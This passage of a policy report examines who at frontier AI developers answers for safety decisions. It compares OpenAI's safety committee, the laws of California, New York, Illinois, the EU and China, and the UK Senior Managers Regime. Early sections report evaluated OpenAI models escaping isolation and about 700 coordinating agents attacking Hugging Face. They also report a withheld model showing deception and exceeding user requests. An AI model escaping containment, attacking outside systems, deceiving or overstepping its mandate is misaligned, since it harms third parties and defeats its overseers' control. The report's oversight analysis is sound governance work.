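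Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, according to the trial transcript cited by Not For Private Gain. He said it had also slowed releases on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had never pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives, and Weissman's charge is too strong if it means that the Foundation never intervenes. But nobody has published which models the committee delayed, for how long or what changed as a result. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything the company would find very hard to accept.

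OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 AI agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee will oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures while there was still time to act.

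The campaigners also found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the SSC oversee the business, although it had hired staff to give out grants. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", but he was answering a question about research staff, so his answer may not reflect his view of the committee. Even so, a few part-time directors without staff would struggle to spot a problem that the company's own responders had underrated. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who co-wrote the report, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

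The agreements may also leave a gap in the SSC's powers before a model is released. The SSC oversees safety practices in development and deployment, but the strongest measure the attorneys general spell out is halting a release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation. The SSC could probably demand safeguards at that stage, but the memorandum does not explicitly let it stop a training run.

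### Who decided OpenAI's changes in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it wanted to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. It also had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI now considered its original *Preparedness Framework* obsolete for systems that could hack on their own. The chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, and a research vice-president, Amelia Glaese, briefed reporters on the change, but their briefing does not establish who ordered the pause or who could have refused it.

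The same month, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had been responsible for identifying and measuring potentially catastrophic abilities in its models. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records that other groups took over the duties but does not identify who decided to dissolve the team. Management would normally decide how to reorganise staff, and California's agreement requires notice only if the SSC's own authority changes.

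Spreading safety work across teams can make sense because people who test models for danger may do it better alongside the people who build them. But outsiders cannot easily tell who is now responsible for it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 included the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes, and three months later the Preparedness team no longer existed.

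In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as people intend. He also helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

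The Foundation, not the company's management, chose Christiano. No regulator assessed him before he took the seat. An assessor would want to discuss his job as a senior technical adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards and his past employment at OpenAI, which he now oversees. The Foundation announced that in his government job he would step back from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That removes the most obvious conflict, but the government also loses his expert help in evaluating other companies' models. Christiano attends the business's board as a non-voting observer, so his appointment also appears to give OpenAI the second Foundation-only director it had promised by late October.

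On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The post had changed hands that summer, after her predecessor announced his departure shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

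Jain gave the reasons, but it is unclear who made the final decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership decides and the SSC can intervene. The committee may have insisted on the cancellation, agreed with it or only heard about it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called it a "seemingly unilateral decision" by the company. He gave OpenAI credit for it but argued that no private company should be making such a choice, because rivals gain customers whenever one developer holds back. He also noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI withheld a version that failed its bar while it continued to sell one with serious faults, and outsiders have little basis for judging where that bar lies.

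On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

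OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests whether they behave as intended before staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before releasing them to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, because the July attack showed that isolation alone was not enough.

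These reviews fill part of the gap before release and improve on a system whose main decision came at launch. However, OpenAI designed them itself, and the attorneys general did not make them a term of their agreements. A review also does little for accountability unless a particular person has to sign it and can refuse. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. If that report is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger but lacked the authority to act on it.

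### Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, like Anthropic and OpenAI, set thresholds for dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They have disclosed less about who decides when a model crosses one.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, "corporate governance bodies" approve the plan for responding to a model that reaches a warning level. The plan can include putting a release on hold. The framework gives three examples of these bodies: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. Because the framework names three possible bodies, it is harder to say which one answers for a particular model.

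Microsoft's framework of the same month was more direct. It gives the final decision on deploying a high-risk model to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. This identifies a small group of senior people, although they may delegate the decision to someone else. Meta's framework, also from that month, left the decision to an unnamed "leadership team" that could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's draft from that period proposed a "risk owner" for each main type of danger. This resembles the 2013 Commission's plan to give every key risk in a bank an owner, but the draft did not identify the owners or set out a power to block a release.

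The table compares the arrangements. Its entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft are as of early 2025. Companies often revise these documents, so the details may have changed since.

| Developer | Person responsible | Committee | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSO, with the chief executive | Board and LTBT, usually informed afterwards | RSO and chief executive, who decide together |
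| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | SSC | Leadership or the SSC, whose power two states protect |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | None named | Three internal councils, given as examples | The council that reviews the response plan |
| Meta (2025) | None named | An unnamed leadership team | The leadership team |
| SpaceXAI (2025 draft) | Unidentified "risk owners" | None named | Not specified |
| Microsoft (2025) | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | None named | The same officers or delegates |

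The leaders of every company in the table can stop a release, so the useful comparison is whether anyone can stop one against their wishes. Only OpenAI has explicitly given that power to a body outside its management. Google DeepMind's councils might use it in practice, but they are part of the company whose product they would be holding up.

Naming a responsible person also doesn't guarantee good safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. xAI had proposed individual risk owners, while Meta, which had not, avoided a failing grade. However, the institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, and its grades cover much more than governance.

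### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft was not among them.

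The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
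- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The design is sensible and resembles how large banks separate the people who manage a risk from the people who check them. The board committee matters most for accountability because it gives internal critics someone to report to above the chief executive. It would also go further than some of the signatories' earlier frameworks, such as Meta's, which sent decisions to a leadership team. OpenAI's SSC already fits much of the description.

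The accord assigns no duty to a named person whom a regulator can hold to it, and such a duty is what makes the equivalent arrangement in a UK bank enforceable. It also does not explicitly give the board committee the power to halt a release, and a committee that can only make sure managers fix problems is weaker than the SSC. Independence is harder to secure at some companies, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and every director therefore depends on his support to be elected.

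The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and has no body to enforce it. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

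A public promise can still have some effect, because journalists and employees can ask each signatory who sits on its committee and what the outside auditor found, and a company without an answer will be embarrassed. This works best on a company that already wants a reputation for caution. Bonta can take OpenAI's nonprofit to court if it strips the SSC of its powers, but the accord gives no official a comparable way to act against Google, Meta or xAI if they never set up a committee.

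## Do existing AI laws make a named person answerable?

No AI law in the United States or the European Union makes a named person at a frontier AI developer answerable to a public authority. California, New York, Illinois and the EU put their duties and fines on the company. In China, a company must give the internet regulator the name of the person responsible for the security of its algorithms, and other laws let officials fine individual managers. In Britain, senior managers at banks answer for the AI their banks use, but nobody at the company that built the model has to answer for it.

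To work like the Senior Managers Regime, a law would have to require the company to name a person, make sure the name reached an authority, place a legal duty on that person, and let the authority penalise them for breaching it. Most AI laws do none of these things or only the first two.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 100 trillion trillion computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the statute's term for a safety framework.

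AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. Only one, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", concerns responsibility inside the company. A developer can meet this requirement by appointing an officer, setting up a committee or dividing the work between departments. No executive has to sign the risk summaries or incident reports that the company sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

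A developer could still give its responsible officer's post some legal force through its published framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If the framework required the officer to approve every release, releasing a model without that approval would break SB 53. But the company decides whether to include such a rule, and it can delete the rule later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises less in its framework gives the state less to enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, makes companies rather than individuals responsible for risk.

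According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. For the smallest such developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 is more useful to a responsible officer who wants to report concerns. A developer may not stop employees who work on the risk of serious incidents from taking their concerns to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. These protections would probably cover Anthropic's RSO. However, the officer does not have to report concerns, whereas a senior manager at a UK bank does.

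### New York dropped its clause on senior personnel

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the National Law Review's summary. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with wording taken almost directly from California's SB 53. Legislators accepted that wording as the base and won a few additions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators pass the agreed changes, and signed those changes in March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

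The amendments to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* removed the clause on senior personnel. They replace the original article with a new one that uses California's phrase "internal governance practices" and does not mention senior staff. The original clause only required that someone be designated, and did not make that person liable. It would still have given the state someone to question about a failure, and later legislation could have attached duties to the role.

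New York does require some names. From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's addresses and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. It also names a point of contact and two substitutes. The contact's job is "receiving inquiries relating to this article", so a junior lawyer with no say over any model could do it. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contacts' details.

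New York's biggest departure from California is the body that receives these statements. The Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers pay for it in proportion to shares that the department sets. The office has several powers:

- it receives reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must send within 72 hours, and regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
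- it can write regulations to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements;
- it can fine a developer $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for a missing or false disclosure statement.

The attorney general handles the more serious breaches, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law firm Davis Polk also describes this split between the two enforcers. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

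Putting AI oversight in a financial regulator could matter more than the law's current wording suggests. The department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar lead on AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to designate a chief information security officer, who must sign a yearly compliance filing along with the firm's most senior executive. The new office decides what a developer's disclosure statement must contain, so it could ask who is in charge of the company's safety framework, though a developer might challenge the demand in court.

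Developers must file a disclosure statement to operate in New York, but the Act does not currently let the office approve or reject the people who run them. The penalties fall on the company, so an executive who ignored the framework would face whatever discipline the company chose.

### Illinois will have auditors look at who is in charge

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

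Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation". The word "empowerment" is valuable because an auditor who took it seriously would have to check that these people had the power to carry out their assigned duties, as the 2013 Commission wanted for banks. The audit could reveal that a responsible officer had no staff, or that the chief executive routinely overruled them.

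The Senate's text also contains sensible protections for the auditor. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor must be able to see unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment in 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review.

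The Illinois bill still does not make anyone personally answerable. It assumes that a developer has designated senior people but does not directly require it to, and it gives those people no duty towards the state. The lead auditor must sign the audit report and certify the results, and the report must list everyone who worked on the audit, but the audit provisions do not require the developer's own executives to sign. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties, and a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft lists the same maximums as New York's.

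The three state laws are so similar that, Davis Wright Tremaine argues, they set a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models across the country. The other two laws adopted California's wording and, like California's, do not require a named officer. President Trump's efforts to limit state regulation of AI could weaken these laws, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

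### The EU's fines and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act imposes much larger fines than the American states do. A provider of a general-purpose AI model must document how it works. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market or society, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine any of these general-purpose model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine falls on the "provider", which in practice is the company.

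A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This resembles a UK senior manager's duty to inform the regulator. But the representative can be a company, and its role is to handle paperwork and deal with officials. It need not have any influence over whether a model is safe to release.

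The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes into more detail about people. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its commitment on "systemic risk responsibility allocation" requires signatories to define "clear responsibilities" for managing these risks across all levels of the organisation. It separates four jobs:

- overseeing how the company handles risk, typically through a board committee;
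- managing the risks, which falls to the executives whose research or products create them;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- assuring the board that the company's processes are adequate, for example through internal audit.

The Code suggests that a company give the monitoring job to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development. Under that structure, Jared Kaplan could not hold the job while serving as Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic has signed the Code, but it could give the job to somebody other than its RSO. The structure is also optional, because a signatory may divide responsibilities differently if the result suits the organisation and its risks.

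Signatories to the Code have to describe how they allocate responsibility in the safety framework they give to the AI Office, so officials should learn which posts carry which duties, though not necessarily who holds them. A developer can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Code divides responsibility more carefully than any of the American laws, but if an executive neglects the job, the Commission can investigate and fine the company and cannot fine or remove the executive.

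### China's person responsible for algorithm security

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover online services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate content, and give the provider "primary responsibility" for algorithm security. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing system requires the company to name a person responsible for algorithm security. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 extend the filing duty to public chatbots with the same potential influence, so a frontier developer such as DeepSeek must also name someone.

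These filings show that a government can routinely collect the names of responsible people from AI companies. But the algorithm rules do not list the named person's duties, and their fines apply to the provider. The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) where no other law applies.

Broader Chinese laws make individuals liable. Under the Cybersecurity Law, companies that run networks must appoint someone responsible for network security, and officials can fine managers who are directly responsible for certain breaches. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, companies that handle large amounts of personal data must appoint a person in charge of protecting it and give the authorities that person's name. In serious cases, officials can fine the people directly responsible up to 1 million yuan and bar them for a period from working as directors or senior managers of the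 companies involved. The ban is similar to a prohibition order in UK finance.

Even so, China has no senior managers regime for AI safety. Nobody vets the person responsible for algorithm security before the appointment. The penalties in the broader laws apply to whoever was directly responsible for a breach, who may not be the person named in the filing. The rules also reflect the state's interest in controlling online content. A company could satisfy officials by naming a content moderator as its responsible person, without putting anyone in charge of the risk that its model could help build a biological weapon.

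### Britain covers the bank and leaves out the developer

Britain has no equivalent of SB 53, but the Senior Managers Regime already covers financial firms' use of AI. If a bank uses a developer's model to help decide loan applications, and an update makes the model reject creditworthy applicants, the senior manager in charge of lending has to account to the regulators for the checks the bank had in place. The developer's responsible officer does not, because supplying a model is not in itself a regulated financial activity.

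*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports that many firms said they had little visibility into the models they buy or influence over how those models behave, but still expected to remain responsible. A bank can test a model, monitor its results and stop using it, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained it or order the developer to fix it. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the financial regulators then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. This oversight aims to keep those services running and does not extend the Senior Managers Regime to the supplier's executives.

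In an October 2022 discussion paper, the Bank of England, PRA and FCA raised the idea of requiring banks to have a separate senior manager for AI. Most respondents opposed it, according to the summary of responses published a year later, largely because they thought that firms use AI for many different purposes and that the managers of each business area are better placed to answer for it. The regulators did not propose such a role. However, the PRA has taken a step in that direction for larger banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Since May 2024, it has expected each of them to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing the risks of the models it uses, which can include AI.

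The FCA returned to the question in January 2026. Its board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030, and the FCA invited views on whether the regime was still fit for purpose, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* (2026). Mills published his review on 6 July after receiving 140 written submissions.

Mills concluded that the regime remains sound and reported that no firm had argued for changing its model of accountability. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) note in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that his review did not recommend any new senior manager functions. Firms have an obvious interest in avoiding another role in which regulators can hold someone to account, so their agreement is weak evidence that the present rules are enough. Mills was also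 assessing the rules of the organisation he worked for. His reasoning is more persuasive than the firms' support because he identified where the regime is likely to come under strain.

Mills divided AI use into five levels according to what the human does. At the first three, a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it or decides after seeing its recommendation. He thought the regime worked well at these levels. At the fourth, AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. At the fifth, AI acts within set limits while a person monitors the results. Responsibility remains clear on paper at the top two levels, but a manager may struggle to show that they had meaningful control, especially if the model changes over time. Mills recommended that the FCA monitor how quickly firms move towards these levels and clarify what it expects of managers. The FCA's board and executives will decide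 whether to accept his recommendations.

The case against a separate AI manager at a bank does not apply to a frontier developer. A bank uses AI as one of many tools, spread across lending, fraud detection and customer service. A developer's business is the model itself, and the decision to release it comes at an identifiable moment, so naming one person to answer for that decision is much easier.

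One of Mills's arguments for the existing regime applies even more strongly to developers. He suggested that in a technological arms race, personal accountability could stop firms from treating regulators' penalties as "a priced risk rather than a constraint". Frontier developers are in such a race, and many of the companies that supply the banks could easily afford the fines they face under American state law.

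The table lists what each law requires. The UK row covers people at regulated financial firms that use AI and does not apply to developers.

| Law | Must a person be named? | Does the name reach an authority? | Does the person owe a legal duty? | Can the person be penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | No; the company pays up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only contacts for inquiries | Yes, the contacts' names | Only to receive inquiries | No; the company pays up to $3 million per violation |
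| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (audits from 2028) | Not expressly, but auditors assess the designation of senior staff | Possibly, through the audit report | No | No; the company pays up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories assign duties to posts, not necessarily to named people | The AI Office sees how duties are allocated | No; the duty falls on the provider | No; the provider pays up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
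| China, algorithm rules and related laws | Yes | Yes | Not spelled out in the algorithm rules | Yes, under cybersecurity and data laws, if directly responsible |
| UK, Senior Managers Regime | Yes | Yes, for approval | Yes | Yes, with a fine or a ban |

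## What would approval by a regulator, with a written list of duties, add?

Approval would give a regulator a say in whom a developer appoints as its responsible officer. A written list of duties, filed with the regulator, would force the company to show who is responsible for each dangerous part of its work. For AI, the list is probably more useful than approval, because an official can spot a missing duty without knowing how to test a model. In Britain, the government and regulators are cutting back the approval requirements of the Senior Managers Regime. In October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed that banks and the largest investment firms should be able to fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of seeking approval.

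### How a bank gets a senior manager approved

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the employer applies for approval, not the candidate. A large bank that has chosen a new chief risk officer, for example, must first satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper, so the regulator is checking an assessment the bank has already made. The bank then sends the PRA an application with the candidate's employment history, a statement of responsibilities and, usually, a plan for filling gaps in the candidate's knowledge. The candidate cannot take up the post until the PRA approves. The regulators can fine someone who knowingly does a senior manager's job without approval.

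Officials compare the application with their own records and can ask other regulators about the candidate. They interview people for the most important posts at the largest firms and decide many other applications on paper. An interview can reveal what a form leaves out, such as whether a candidate for risk officer has ever refused a chief executive.

The regulator may approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that the person is fit and proper, so the firm has to show this and the regulator can refuse without proving that the candidate is unfit. It has three months to decide, not counting time spent waiting for information it has requested from the firm. It can also approve someone for a limited period or attach conditions.

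If the regulator refuses a candidate or imposes a condition, it must issue a warning notice, consider the reply and then issue a decision notice, which the firm or candidate can challenge in a tribunal. The UK government reported in April 2026 that these notices can carry a stigma, so regulators seldom use conditions and time limits. An official with moderate doubts about a candidate is therefore likely either to approve them outright or to start a dispute.

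Each approval covers one job at one firm, so a risk officer who moves to another bank needs a new approval. The regulators can withdraw an approval if the holder stops being fit and proper, and the holder can challenge the withdrawal in the tribunal. The firm must tell the regulator when a senior manager leaves.

### What "fit and proper" means

The regulators' test has three parts. Under honesty, integrity and reputation, they consider criminal convictions, findings of fraud, dismissals from earlier jobs and whether the candidate has been truthful with regulators. A conviction does not automatically rule someone out. Under competence and capability, they consider training, experience and whether the candidate has enough time for the job. Under financial soundness, they look for unpaid court debts and bankruptcies, though a candidate does not need to be wealthy.

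Much of this test would apply to AI unchanged. An official doesn't need to know machine learning to find out whether a candidate misled a previous regulator, or whether a company expects its responsible officer to fit the job around another one. Judging whether the candidate understands the risks would be harder.

### Statements, maps and handovers

A bank must divide a set of prescribed responsibilities among its senior managers, including responsibility for its defences against financial crime, the independence of its internal auditors and the protection of whistleblowers. Some of these responsibilities normally go to non-executive directors, because the executives would otherwise be checking themselves. A senior manager must also have overall responsibility for each remaining business area and activity.

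The regulators expect one person to hold each prescribed responsibility. Two people may share one if the firm can justify it, for instance during a handover or in a job share, but each is then accountable for all of it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have to justify having its chief executive and RSO make the final determination on risk together, and the RSO could not escape responsibility by saying that the chief executive had really decided.

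Each manager's duties go into a signed statement of responsibilities. Even if a bank's 20 managers all file accurate statements, the bank may still have a duty that nobody holds, and none of the statements would show the gap. Banks therefore also keep a management responsibilities map, a single document for the whole firm. It sets out who holds each responsibility, whom they report to, what each committee decides and which matters the board keeps for itself. The PRA (2026) publishes its expectations for the contents of both documents, and its supervisors can compare the two.

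When a senior manager leaves, a bank must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information they need to do the job, including any unresolved breaches and any concerns the regulators have raised. Banks usually meet this duty with a written handover note. A new risk officer who has received one cannot easily claim later that they did not know about a problem it described.

### Applications and waiting times

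In the 2024–25 financial year, the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA approved 5,264, according to the UK government. The FCA approved about 21 per working day, so most candidates cannot have received prolonged scrutiny.

In 2023 the regulators had a considerable backlog, and firms named slow decisions as one of the regime's biggest problems. A bank waiting for approval may have to leave an important post empty or rely on temporary cover, and the candidate may accept another offer. The regulators have since caught up. In the most recent quarter reported by April 2026, the FCA decided 99.7% of applications within three months and 94.7% within two (FCA, 2026). The PRA decided all of its applications within three months and 98% within two.

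These figures show how quickly the regulators work but not how strict they are. A count of approvals leaves out refusals and withdrawn applications. Even a full count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because a firm that learns of the regulator's doubts can withdraw its application before a formal notice, and other firms may never put a weak candidate forward. Few refusals could mean that the regulators approve almost everyone, or that firms filter out weak candidates because they expect a check.

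A frontier AI regulator would receive far fewer applications for approval than the FCA. If each of the 12 companies that have adopted safety frameworks had five posts needing approval, the regulator would have 60 people to assess, which is about as many as the FCA approves in three working days. It would have time to interview every candidate, speak to former colleagues and read the risk assessments the person had signed. Delay would still be a problem, because a developer with a vacant safety post might go on training and releasing models.

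### What Britain changed in 2025 and 2026

The government asked for evidence on the regime in 2023, and most firms said they valued its clear accountability but found it expensive to run. In July 2025 the Treasury, FCA and PRA published linked proposals that aimed to halve the regime's burden. The regulators proposed changes they could make themselves, while the Treasury proposed changes that needed an Act of Parliament. The Treasury's most important proposal would end the rule that every senior manager needs approval in advance. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025) said that removing some roles from this requirement could significantly reduce the burden on firms.

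On 22 April 2026, the regulators published their first decisions as final rules, in the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) and the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). The rules kept the approval requirement but loosened the procedures around it. Under the old "12-week rule", a firm could cover an unexpected vacancy without approval for 12 weeks, and needed the regulator's decision on a successor within that time. A firm now has 12 weeks to submit an application, and the temporary manager can stay until the regulator decides. Firms also have up to six months to report changes to statements and maps, according to Linklaters' *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes* (2026). Most of the new rules took effect on 24 April, and the rest followed in July and September, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers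 and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026).

On the same day in April the UK government announced what it would ask Parliament to change:

- regulators will be able to list senior posts that a firm can fill by assessing the candidate itself and notifying them;
- they will still be able to insist on advance approval for one of those posts at a particular firm;
- the deadline for deciding an application will fall from three months to two;
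- the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities will move out of the Act and into the regulators' rulebooks;
- a firm will be able to ask for a conditional or time-limited approval without setting off the formal notices.

The government also decided not to extend the regime for now to stock exchanges and clearing houses, although Parliament had passed the powers to do so in 2023. Its consultation drew 58 responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade associations, and most respondents supported fewer approvals. Some said that the UK's rules on individual accountability deter candidates from abroad, especially Americans. The regime does cost firms money, but because they benefit when it is relaxed, their support is weak evidence that approval adds little.

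A minority of respondents thought standards would vary between firms and the process would lose the regulator's objectivity. They also warned that a UK firm might accept an unsuitable candidate under pressure from its parent company, and that regulators would be less aware of turnover in senior posts. The government answered that notified managers would have the same duties as approved ones, and that regulators could still act on concerns after an appointment.

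The Financial Services and Markets Bill contains the changes, as HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) notes. The bill passed from the House of Lords to the Commons on 15 September and was still there in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

The regulators began consulting on how to use the Bill before it passed. On 22 October they proposed replacing approval with notification for some senior posts at banks, insurers and the largest firms regulated only by the FCA. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) said that the number of roles facing enhanced checks would "fall significantly". The regulators would also end formal certification for about 139,000 less senior staff, though firms would still have to make sure these staff were competent. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators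 Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported the FCA's estimate that the whole package would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them, which implies a current cost of roughly £430 million a year.

The FCA acknowledged that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm as a result. It is relying on firms' own checks and on the threat of action against managers afterwards. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reported similar warnings from lawyers. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of that year and bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament passes the Bill.

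Ireland's central bank also plans a 60% cut in the number of roles that need its advance approval, after an external review found that its list was much longer than those of other countries, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026).

Regulators in both countries concluded that they had been checking too many people in advance, but neither plans to abandon advance checks for the most important posts. A regime for AI developers could take this approach from the start, requiring approval for the few people who decide whether a model is safe enough to use and only notification for the rest.

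### A responsibilities map for a fictional developer

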